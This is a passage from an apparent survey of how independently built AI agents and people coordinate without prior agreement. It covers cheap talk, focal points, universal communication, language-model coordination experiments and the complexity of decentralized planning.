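The partners must also define the entropy bonus in the same way. The proof that training leads to a single policy covers a bonus that encourages unpredictability in the current decision, which is the version in standard training code. Another natural version also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can be unpredictable later. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which this version can produce two incompatible policies, however large the bonus is. Two actions each earn a high reward if both players choose the same one, and a match on either leads to an extra round with ten pointless actions. Because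 agents can be unpredictable in the extra round, a larger bonus gives them more reason to settle on one of the two actions. Two teams that agreed only to "use a large entropy bonus" could therefore get very different results.

### Using attention as a signal

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* tests its attention signal with a game in which two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately chooses one of five cards. They score 1 if they choose the same card and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with other-play or high entropy did no better than chance (0.2) in cross-play.

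The paper's method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner was looking one step earlier. An extra training objective teaches the agents to look at the objects their partner will look at next. With MATE, agents from separate runs averaged 0.823, close to the 0.872 they scored with their training partners. Cross-play scores fell to chance after removing any one of the method's three parts, which are other-play, the partner's map and the extra objective.

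MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in two larger tasks. In a foraging game where agents had to collect each apple together, it scored 0.446, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In OvercookedV2 it scored 132.2, compared with 116.8 for other-play. The OvercookedV2 result is less certain, because the standard error for other-play was 10.9 and the agents could see a common area in only about two thirds of the steps.

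MATE requires a known list of symmetries and, during training, a detector that identifies the relevant objects. It also gives the agents a channel whose meaning they already share, since each can tell which card the other is looking at, much as players can see which lever a partner has pulled. With five levers, players who always move to a lever neither has pulled are certain to match by the third round, so seven steps would be enough for a perfect score if both agents followed that rule.

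The paper tested MATE only with AI partners trained by the same method. A person or another company's agent might not provide a readable map of its attention, and the tested agents scored no better than chance without one.

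## Whether talking first can replace a shared language

With MATE, agents could settle on a card because each saw where the other was looking before they chose. Many strangers can also exchange messages before choosing. Economists call these messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and don't directly affect the payoffs. How much cheap talk helps depends on whether the players already share a language and whether its words can refer to the options in front of them.

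### When the players share a language

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with four restaurants. If they meet at one of the three good ones, each gets 3. If they meet at the poor one by the railway station, each gets 1. If they miss each other, anyone who went to the station loses 2 and anyone else gets 0. Without talking, they could each pick a good restaurant at random, which earns each of them 1 on average, or both go to the station, which also earns each of them 1.

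If Susan can say "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto has two reasons to believe her. The message is self-signalling, because she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true. It is also self-committing, because going to Eatery 2 is her best choice if she expects him to believe it. Farrell and Rabin conclude that both players get 3 in every reasonable equilibrium if it is common knowledge that players believe such messages.

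When players always receive the same payoff, a speaker never gains by misleading the listener about her plan. Suppose Ann plans action a, and let G(a, b) be the payoff each receives if Bob plays b. If Bob knows her plan, he picks the b that maximizes G(a, b), so no false belief could lead him to a choice that earns Ann more.

Two people who speak at once may name different places. Farrell and Rabin argue that in pure coordination this problem disappears if they can talk for long enough, because at worst one of them can give up and say "you choose".

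### Why the players can still ignore the talk

Suppose Bob ignores everything Ann says and pulls one of ten levers at random. Ann then has no reason to connect her words with her plans, so she may as well speak at random. If she does, Bob is right to ignore her. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and they match one time in ten. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and one exists in every game with cheap talk.

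Players can also attach the words to the levers in different ways. With ten words and ten levers there are 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one codes, including one in which "lever 3" means lever 4. Each works perfectly if both players use it. Farrell and Rabin call such differences between equilibria inessential, because the players do equally well in all of them. The differences do matter for strangers, because two players who draw their codes independently at random pick the same lever only one time in ten.

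Farrell and Rabin avoid both problems with the "rich-language assumption" that the players already share a language in which they can express and understand the message. The players may still distrust a message, but they will understand it. This is a sensible assumption about two English speakers, and Farrell and Rabin are probably right that they would not babble. But English is itself a convention, and its speakers can do without a prior agreement about levers only because they already agree on what words mean.

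### Aumann's objection

Even when players share a language, an announcement may be uninformative if their interests differ. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection with a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin call Artemis and Calliope, each choose what to hunt. The table gives Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
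| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag is Artemis's best choice only if she thinks there is at least a 7/8 chance that Calliope will hunt stag too. Her announcement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis does best by hunting stag as well. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to believe it even if she plans to hunt rabbits, since she then earns 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the players learn nothing about what they will do from an agreement to hunt stag.

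Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talking would help a good deal. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's conjecture in an experiment. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Schlag and Vida (2015) model talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions, and focus on equilibria in which players believe messages whenever possible. In these equilibria, talk about plans leads both players to hunt stag, while talk about a choice already made is useless. A hunter who has already set out after rabbits has good reason to say she is hunting stag, but one who has yet to choose would want to keep her word if Calliope believed it.

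The objection does not apply to players who share their payoffs. If the hunters split everything equally, each earns 4 when one hunts rabbits and the other hunts stag. If Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, she would then want Calliope to know, because Calliope would hunt rabbits too and each would earn 7.

### When words cannot refer to the levers

Suppose Ann and Bob are fluent in English but, as before, have only their private numberings of the levers. They are in separate rooms and can talk by telephone for as long as they like. Ann can promise to pull the lever she calls 1, and Bob can believe her, but he doesn't know which lever that is on his own list.

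No conversation will tell him:

1. Before they talk, every way of matching Ann's list to Bob's is equally likely.
2. If someone secretly changed which of Bob's levers corresponded to which of Ann's, neither player would notice. They would say the same things with the same probabilities.
3. Every conversation is therefore equally likely under every correspondence, so by Bayes' rule all correspondences remain equally likely after it.
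4. Whatever the players decide to pull, they match with probability 1/n, which is ½ for two levers.

The argument fails if the players have any word or phrase that picks out the same lever for both, such as "the scratched one", but they may wrongly believe that they have one. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine two speakers whose translations are perfect except that "left" and "right" are swapped, along with related pairs such as "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise". Their conversation could seem entirely sensible to both. If Ann and Bob had the same problem, they would discover it only when they pulled their levers.

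By talking first, players can still agree on plans that don't require naming a lever. In the two-stage lever game, for example, they can agree that both will repeat their choice after a match and that, after a miss, Ann will stay and Bob will switch. They still match only half the time in the first round, but they then match in the second round for certain, which raises their expected total from 0.5 to 1.

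### Pointing as free practice

If Ann and Bob are in the same room, they can point. When both know that Ann leads, she points at a lever, Bob follows, and they are certain to match. Without an agreed leader, they may both point at once. Each attempt then works like a round of repeated play, except that a miss carries no penalty.

With two levers, the players can point at random until they point at the same one, and then stay with it. Each round gives them a fresh ½ chance of a match, so after k practice rounds the real pull succeeds with probability

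1 − (½)ᵏ⁺¹

The probability of success is 0.75 after one practice round, 0.875 after two and 0.9375 after three. With ten levers, players who choose between the two levers they have already pointed at succeed with probability 1 − 0.9 × (½)ᵏ after k practice rounds, or about 0.89 after three.

These figures assume that both players treat a match as something to repeat. If Ann repeats after a match and Bob switches, every match leads to a miss. Writing mₜ for the probability of a match in round t, and assuming they still choose at random after a miss,

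mₜ₊₁ = ½ (1 − mₜ)

The probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, so after three practice rounds these two players are worse off than if they had pulled without practising. They can avoid this if they also share a language, because they can say "repeat" without naming a lever.

By pointing, the players learn both whether they agree and which lever the other has in mind. Suppose instead that they can't see each other but hear a bell whenever their practice choices match. With two levers this makes no difference, since a miss reveals the other player's choice. With ten levers, their best strategy is for Ann to stay on one lever while Bob tries the others in turn. After three practice rounds, the real pull succeeds with probability 0.4. If they could point, a leader and a follower would need only one practice round to coordinate.

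### Learning what a partner's words mean

A player can also learn a partner's language by acting on it and watching the results. Suppose only one of ten levers wins in each round. Ann sees which one and sends Bob a word from a private code with one word for each lever. Bob pulls a lever and then learns which one was the winner, so he has to guess only the first time he hears each word. If he rules out levers he has already matched to other words, he makes about seven mistakes on average before he knows the whole code.

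*Decentralized Language Learning Through Acting* (Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein) presents an algorithm for learning of this kind. Each agent uses Bayesian filtering to update its beliefs about what messages mean as it acts. The agents learn while working towards a shared goal, so they don't need a separate training period. *Language Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein, 2005) reports that its approach lets agents converge on coordinated communication and action over time.

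How quickly an agent learns depends partly on how clearly outcomes reveal meanings. If a word has two equally likely meanings and each outcome points to the right one 80 per cent of the time, three outcomes that point to the same meaning raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.985. If outcomes are equally likely under both meanings, the agent never learns which meaning is right.

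Learning can also fail if both players adjust at once, just as two players who both change levers after a miss can miss again. If Bob mixes up the meanings of Ann's two words, and she swaps the words at the same time as he swaps his readings, he will still misunderstand her.

Shared surroundings can reduce trial and error. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues have agents base their messages on learned representations of what they observe, so that the environment provides a common language. The agents must then perceive and represent the world in compatible ways, which may be easier to arrange than a shared vocabulary but is still something they need to have in common.

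### Trying every interpretation

Juba and Sudan ask what is possible with no assumption about the partner's language. In their setup, Bob is a program with limited time that needs the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, and Alice, his partner, may be far more powerful. Alice counts as helpful if some efficient program could get the right answers from her, regardless of what anyone has said to her before.

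They prove that, for the hardest problems in a class called PSPACE, a single Bob can get the right answer from every helpful Alice. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. Bob's expected running time is polynomial in the size of the question, although the polynomial depends on Alice. Even if Alice is unhelpful or deceptive, he gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3.

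Bob works through a list of every possible interpreter, meaning every program that could translate between his questions and Alice's messages:

1. He picks an interpreter, a time limit and a candidate answer.
2. He asks Alice, through the interpreter, to prove that the answer is right. For this he uses an interactive proof, a dialogue in which a weak checker can test the claims of a powerful partner it does not trust.
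3. If the proof succeeds in most of many repetitions, he accepts the answer. Otherwise he moves on.

Bob loses time on a wrong interpreter but almost never accepts a false answer from it. He retries each interpreter with longer time limits, so none can delay him forever, and he eventually gives the right one enough time. Bob also runs a slow method of solving the problem alone, so he finishes even if Alice never helps.

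Interactive proofs can check answers only to problems in PSPACE, and Juba and Sudan show that Bob has the same limit. A class of Alices is closed under translation if, for each Alice in it, it also contains versions of her who speak every efficiently translatable language. For any problem outside PSPACE and any such class of helpful Alices, every Bob fails with some Alice in the class. That Alice could help somebody, but this Bob can't tell her good answers from misleading ones.

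### Partners who expect a password

This method's running time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that can interpret Alice. Juba and Sudan prove that no Bob can avoid this unless randomized programs can solve every PSPACE problem efficiently, in which case he would not need Alice.

The proof gives each Alice a different k-bit password σ, and she replies with an empty message unless Bob's message starts with σ. She is still helpful, because a program that knows σ can use her easily, and that program is only about k bits longer than one for an Alice without a password. But there are 2ᵏ possible passwords, and each failed attempt rules out only one. If Bob doesn't run long enough to try them all, he misses at least one, and the Alice with that password sends him only empty messages. If he still answers correctly, he could have done so without her.

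At a million attempts per second, finding a 40-bit password takes about six days on average, and a 60-bit one takes about 18,000 years. The secret code of a socially intelligent group creates the same difficulty. In the ten-word example, Bob learned the code after about seven mistakes because he got separate feedback on each word. If he could only test a complete code and learn whether all of it was right, he would need about 1.8 million tries on average.

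Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge that inefficiency has been a main criticism of this approach. One remedy is to assume that the partner's designer had typical users in mind and that the user knows roughly what those users are like. Suppose the user gives the right interpreter a prior probability of w and tries interpreters from most to least probable. The user then needs at most 1/w tries, or 100 if w = 0.01, because no more than 1/w interpreters can be at least that probable. But a user can be confident that its prior is good only if it already knows something about how partners communicate, which is a form of prior agreement.

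### Why the user must be able to check

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the method to goals of any kind. A user wants to achieve something with the help of a server whose language it doesn't know, and an imaginary referee decides whether the user has succeeded.

One of their examples involves two printers. In each round the user receives a bit, 0 or 1, and wants it printed. One printer prints the bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite. Without feedback, no strategy works with both, because every bit the user sends is right for one printer and wrong for the other. Over an endless series of bits, at least one of them will keep making mistakes. If the user can see whether the last bit came out right, it can easily handle either printer by sending bits unchanged at first and switching to the opposite bits if the output is wrong.

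Goldreich and colleagues call this ability to detect failure sensing. They prove that one universal user can succeed with every server in a class if it can list the possible strategies, and each strategy comes with a test that meets two conditions:

- For every server in the class, some strategy has a test that stops reporting failure within a known number of rounds.
- Whenever a strategy fails with a server in the class, its test keeps reporting failure.

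The universal user runs each strategy for its known number of rounds and abandons it at the next report of failure. By the second condition, it never stays with a strategy that doesn't work. By the first, it never abandons a suitable one once it gets there. (If the tests are only probably right, it has to go through the list repeatedly.)

This doesn't conflict with Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem about forgiving partners, because the user only has to succeed with servers that let it see success within a known time. The delaying partners in the theorem's proof have no such time limit.

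For a task with a single, finite attempt, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. A universal user has to decide when to stop, and if it reliably stops only after succeeding, its decision to stop is itself a test of success. Sensing isn't always necessary in longer tasks where failed attempts do no harm. For example, a user that needs only one good copy of each page can print the page in every format without finding out which one worked, but a player with one pull can't try every option.

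### When both players are searching

In most of this theory, only one party has to interpret the other. Goldreich and colleagues also consider two parties who each have a goal and each use a universal strategy. Both succeed if each party's strategy is among those the other's can handle. This requirement resembles the grain of truth condition and is hard to meet for a similar reason.

For example, suppose a player choosing between two levers switches after every two rounds without a match. This strategy succeeds with a partner who never switches. But if both players use it and start on different levers, they switch at the same time and never match. Proving that each player's strategy works with a stationary partner is therefore not enough to show that the two strategies work together.

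Talking first can replace prior agreement on the options most quickly when both players understand what a message refers to, since one message may then be enough. Players without that shared understanding can learn from feedback. This takes a few rounds if they can learn one word at a time, but exponentially many if they learn only whether an entire protocol works. In a one-shot game with identical levers, no common reference and no practice, talking for longer doesn't improve the players' chances.

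## Whether very capable reasoners would choose the same solution

Strangers who can't talk or practise may still be able to reason their way to the same choice. An optimistic argument for this has three premises:

- Among the ways to coordinate, exactly one is the most reasonable.
- Any sufficiently capable reasoner can find it.
- Each player expects the other to find it and act on it.

If all three hold, the players coordinate at their first meeting without having agreed on anything. The argument works when nine levers give a reward of 1 and a tenth gives 0.9, but not when all ten levers are identical and unnamed. Most real problems lie between these cases, because their options differ in many ways and several of those differences could be a reason to choose one option.

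### Where the argument comes from

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads, so two people drawn from the group would match about 75 per cent of the time. He also asked where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning that it stands out to all players, so each expects the others to choose it. His respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, and their familiarity with that line may explain their agreement on the station better than any general principle.

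John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a principle that would work for every game. The method in their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) selects a single equilibrium for each game, regardless of how the players label the game. Between two equilibria, it selects the one that is better for everybody. If neither is better for everybody, it selects the less risky one.

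These two criteria can conflict. In the stag hunt described earlier, each hunter earns 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Stag is better for both, but rabbits are less risky:

1. As before, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 7/8 likely to hunt stag.
2. If every value of that probability is equally likely, each hunter has a 1/8 chance of preferring stag.
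3. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 1/8, rabbits earn 7.125 and stag earns 1.125.

The 1988 theory puts payoffs first and selects stag. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that relies on risk alone and selects rabbits. A hunter who followed the first theory and met one who followed the second would get nothing. Few people had thought harder about this question than Harsanyi, so his change of mind is evidence that capable reasoners can disagree about which solution is most reasonable. Players who always receive the same payoff as each other are less exposed to this conflict. If each has two actions, the better equilibrium is always the less risky one too, because any given mismatch leaves them further below the better result than below the worse one.

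In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that a "superrational" player assumes equally rational players with the same problem will reach the same answer, and therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperating. Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty acquaintances, each of whom made one choice that counted against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a lone defector earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. The six people who cooperated earned $15 each, and the fourteen who defected earned $43 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

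Superrationality is more plausible in coordination games than in that game, because players who share their payoffs have no temptation to defect. It leads them to adopt the same policy, but they may still act differently. For example, if both decide to pull the first lever on their own private lists, they may pull different levers.

### Whether standing out is a reason

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that the fact that an option stands out gives a rational player no reason to choose it. Suppose one of ten levers is red and the other nine are grey, and Ann and Bob each know that they have both noticed this. Ann should pull the red lever if she expects Bob to pull it. But Bob should pull it only if he expects Ann to, and what he expects of her depends on what he thinks she expects of him, so this reasoning never gives either of them a reason to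 pull it.

If Ann thinks Bob will pull the red lever with probability r and otherwise pick evenly among the grey ones, red is her best choice whenever r is above 1/10. But Bob's rationality doesn't guarantee that r is even this high, because if each expects the other to pick a grey lever at random, picking a grey lever is a best response for both.

People tend to choose what stands out. David Lewis suggested in *Convention* (1969) that they may do so as a last resort. If Ann knows that Bob has this tendency, she has an excellent reason to pull the red lever. But her reason depends on Bob's psychology, and she couldn't assume that every rational stranger has the same tendency.

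Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a reply known as team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" and then carries out their own part of the answer. If both players pull the red lever, they always match, but if both pick at random, they match only one time in ten, so both pull the red lever. This seems right when one plan is clearly best. It does not help if one lever is red and another is scratched, because two plans are then equally good.

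### Several natural choices

Researchers can test the premises on language models, because the models are capable, come from separate companies, and can be put in the same situation hundreds of times. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can guarantee 5 points by removing the wall. If she uses the light instead and Bob reads it correctly with probability p, the pair averages 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points. That average is 0 if Bob has to guess (p = ½), and it exceeds 5 only when p is above ¾. Removing the wall is therefore a good candidate for the only reasonable choice between strangers.

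Many models did not choose the same solution. When Hayler and colleagues prompted models 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to signal the cat, which worked with copies of itself but not with other models. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also usually removed it as Alice. As Bob, they usually took a guaranteed 0.5 points when they saw only the light.

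In their written reasoning, the models often described one convention as natural, but not always the same one. In the failed episode described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro paired switching on the light with the first animal named, the cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning, and therefore as meaning "dog". The programs that the models wrote to play the game also used different conventions. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which makes a lit bulb mean "cat". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes it mean "dog". The programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, and −0.51 when programs from different models played together.

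Everyday options can also have several features that stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had run with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When the prompt placed the players in Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning effort often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Each of these years is unique in some respect, so the rule "choose the unique one" doesn't identify a single answer.

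Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one outside the United States, but people trying to match each other mostly chose Florida. Models chose Ontario almost every time when the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others. A reasoner who looks for the logical odd one out will fail to match most people on this question.

### Whether better reasoning helps

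If capable reasoners converge, more capable models and longer reasoning should produce more agreement. The evidence from the cat-and-dog game is mixed. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three newer models removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
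| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 provides the best evidence for the optimistic argument, because more reasoning led it to the safe choice in most cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than Qwen3-14B. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its average score from 3.23 to 0.86, and its reasoning more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the three effort levels, but these differences are within the noise.

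Aharon and colleagues found no clear benefit from extra reasoning in GPT-oss-20B or GPT-oss-120B either. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so a partner's list could have started with a different option.

The newer and larger models are stronger at mathematics and coding, but these results show that such skill does not reliably carry over to recognizing that a convention is missing. The results leave open what a perfect reasoner would do.

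### What players expect of a copy

Superrationality should work best when the partner is a copy. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each model that an identical instance of it was playing the other role. A model with a stable convention could then use the light safely and earn 10 points.

GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 to about 5 per cent, but it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, and now did so only about half the time. As Bob, they also guessed the animal more often when they had seen only the light.

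Even if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Bob may not read a signal the way Alice meant it. Copies give the same answer to the same question, apart from any randomness, but Alice has to choose a signal for an animal, while Bob has to work out the animal from the signal. A single model can use different codes for these two tasks. To rely on a copy, Alice would have to work out what she would do as Bob and choose her signal accordingly.

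Players also have to keep track of what their partner knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested this with a game in which two players each have a profession and try to choose the same word from a list of four. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both professions | stitches | It fits both professions |
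| The tailor knows both, the surgeon only their own | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Each knows only their own | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

In all three cases, both players also know who knows what. Fourteen models each played 90 games with copies of themselves, covering ten pairs of professions, the three cases and three styles of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word nearly every time in the first two cases. Most other models did so in 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second case, compared with one game in sixteen for two players choosing at random. The better-informed player often chose the word for its own profession or the word that fitted both.

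The third case was the hardest. When the prompt asked the models to think about what the other player knew, most of them succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games. Without that instruction they almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. The most common mistake was to choose a word linked to the model's own profession. In some failed games, the model correctly described both players' knowledge in its reasoning but still chose the wrong word.

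The expected answers are open to dispute. In the third case, both players can see that "stitches" is linked to both "scalpel" and "fabric", even if neither knows the other's profession. A reasonable player could choose the word that connects the list instead of the one that doesn't belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, so its high score may partly reflect its own associations between words. Because every model played only with a copy of itself, the study can't show whether separately built models would agree.

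### Agreement that comes from shared training

Two players can agree because each has worked out what the other will do, or because both would have chosen the same option anyway. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may have many of the same inclinations. These act as hidden labels that single out an option for both players even when the rules and payoffs do not.

The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions help separate the two explanations because the instructions in one version were simply to pick an option, and in another to match a partner. Aharon and colleagues scored agreement by multiplying the probability that two randomly chosen answers match by the number of options. Random choice scores 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

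| Group | Amsterdam, just picking | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, just picking | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People agreed little unless they were trying to match. The models agreed almost as much without being asked to match as when they were asked, so most of their agreement can't come from reasoning about a partner. One question offered a choice of money, chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People's score rose from 1.46 to 4.33 when they tried to match, mostly because they chose money, while the models' score fell from 2.80 to 2.71.

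The scores in the table are for models from the same family. When the researchers pooled Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner. Agreement was also lower when people were mixed with GPT-oss-120B than among people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The models' shared tendencies therefore depend partly on their family and differ from people's.

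The order of the options may also have inflated the models' scores. Each model answered each question 30 times in each of three random orders, so two of its answers had about a one-in-three chance of coming from the same order. With five options, a model that always chose the first one listed would score about

5 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5) ≈ 2.3

which is above the human score for trying to match. The models did sometimes choose the first option almost every time. Strangers who received the options in unrelated orders would get no benefit from this habit.

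Hidden labels can help or harm coordination, as in two versions of a small card game studied by Hayler and colleagues. Each player holds one of two cards, and the second player sees the first player's action before acting. In one version, two opposite signalling plans both earn 10 points, and a safe option earns 8. A label-free player should take the 8. But programs from different models averaged 9.53, because most followed alphabetical and numerical order, using action A for card 1 and action C for card 2. In the other version, only the reverse plan earns 10 points every time. Some programs used it and others kept to the alphabetical plan, so programs from different models averaged 6.48. This version has the unique best solution that the optimistic argument requires, but the labels led some programs away from it.

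A similar conflict occurred in a game where one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Both choices are defensible. If matching on the arrow has a payoff of 1, a player should choose it once its partner is just over 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Labels also depend on how each player receives the problem. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German, so an agent that sorts alphabetically in English and one that sorts in German will get opposite orders. When the signals were renamed "red light" and "blue light" but the payoffs stayed the same, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often.

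Separately built models can coordinate very well when the labels have a meaning they all use. In the Hint–Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in the partner's hand. If the hinter has no card like the target, showing one that clearly matches another of the partner's cards may suggest that the target is the remaining card. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast played this game together, they won every game in three of the four situations tested and 92 per cent in the hardest. They could have been reasoning about their partners or following a pattern learned from human conversation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

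Hayler and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which players chose among five identical levers for ten rounds and each player saw a separate random numbering. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 matches and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24. Players who pick at random until they match and then stay on that lever would average 6.4. The models therefore do coordinate without shared names when they can use the results of earlier rounds, although the copies may still share the habit of repeating a success.

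### Writing the principles down

Developers who can't count on their agents to reach the same principles could give them a shared text that states those principles, such as the coordination-friendly definition described earlier. Hayler and colleagues compared their hand-written definition with worked examples of good coordination in three other games. They paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, including with their own copies, and ran five cat-and-dog games for each pairing. The average score was about 3.3 with neither aid and 4.3 with the examples, though these figures are imprecise because each pairing played few games. With the written principles, every pairing scored exactly 5. Models given the examples had to infer the principle themselves, and some pairs still lost points.

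The written principles lead to the excessive caution described earlier, known as under-coordination. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can reveal the answer every time for a total of 50 points. She can instead signal in the first round, and Bob will learn from the result what the signal meant. If both then keep that meaning, they earn 100 points when Bob's first guess is right and 80 when it is wrong.

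The principles lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's average score with its own copies from 95.8 points to exactly 50, and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to exactly 50. They also lowered the score in the card game with two equally good plans from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8. In another game, two players had to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent with the principles, because players sometimes waited for each other to go first.

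Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination preferable to relying on brittle conventions. That is reasonable in a single round, where a wrong guess loses 10 points and the safe choice earns 5. It is much less convincing over ten rounds, where one wrong guess can establish a convention that earns more than playing safe in every round.

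## How hard optimal coordination is to compute

Many of the results so far assume that players can find the best policy, however long it takes. In the worst case, planning for two cooperating agents is far harder than planning for one, and for some partners no program can play a best response.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A planning problem fits this form if the question is whether some policy earns a reward of at least K.

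- P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for a description of length n.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
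- NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE, but P is known to be smaller than EXP and NEXP.

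### Planning for two agents

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compared planning for one agent with planning for several. The results below apply when there are fewer steps than states.

| Who acts | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The full state | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
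| Two or more agents | Separate observations | NEXP-complete |

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every two-agent problem, even if P equals NP. This holds even when the agents' combined observations would always reveal the full state.

The problem is in NEXP because an algorithm can check a proposed joint policy in exponential time. But there are many joint policies to check. In a five-step task, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face 31 observation histories, so it has 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

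Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness using a tiling problem. The task is to cover a square board with tiles of various types, placing a given type, tile-0, in one corner and following rules about which types may be next to each other. The problem's description gives only these rules and the board's width in binary, so a board 1,024 squares wide has a short description but more than a million squares.

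They turn this into a task for two agents:

1. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent the location of one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
3. Each agent repeats its location, one bit at a time.
4. The team loses a point if the tiles break a rule, or if the agents name different tiles for the same square.

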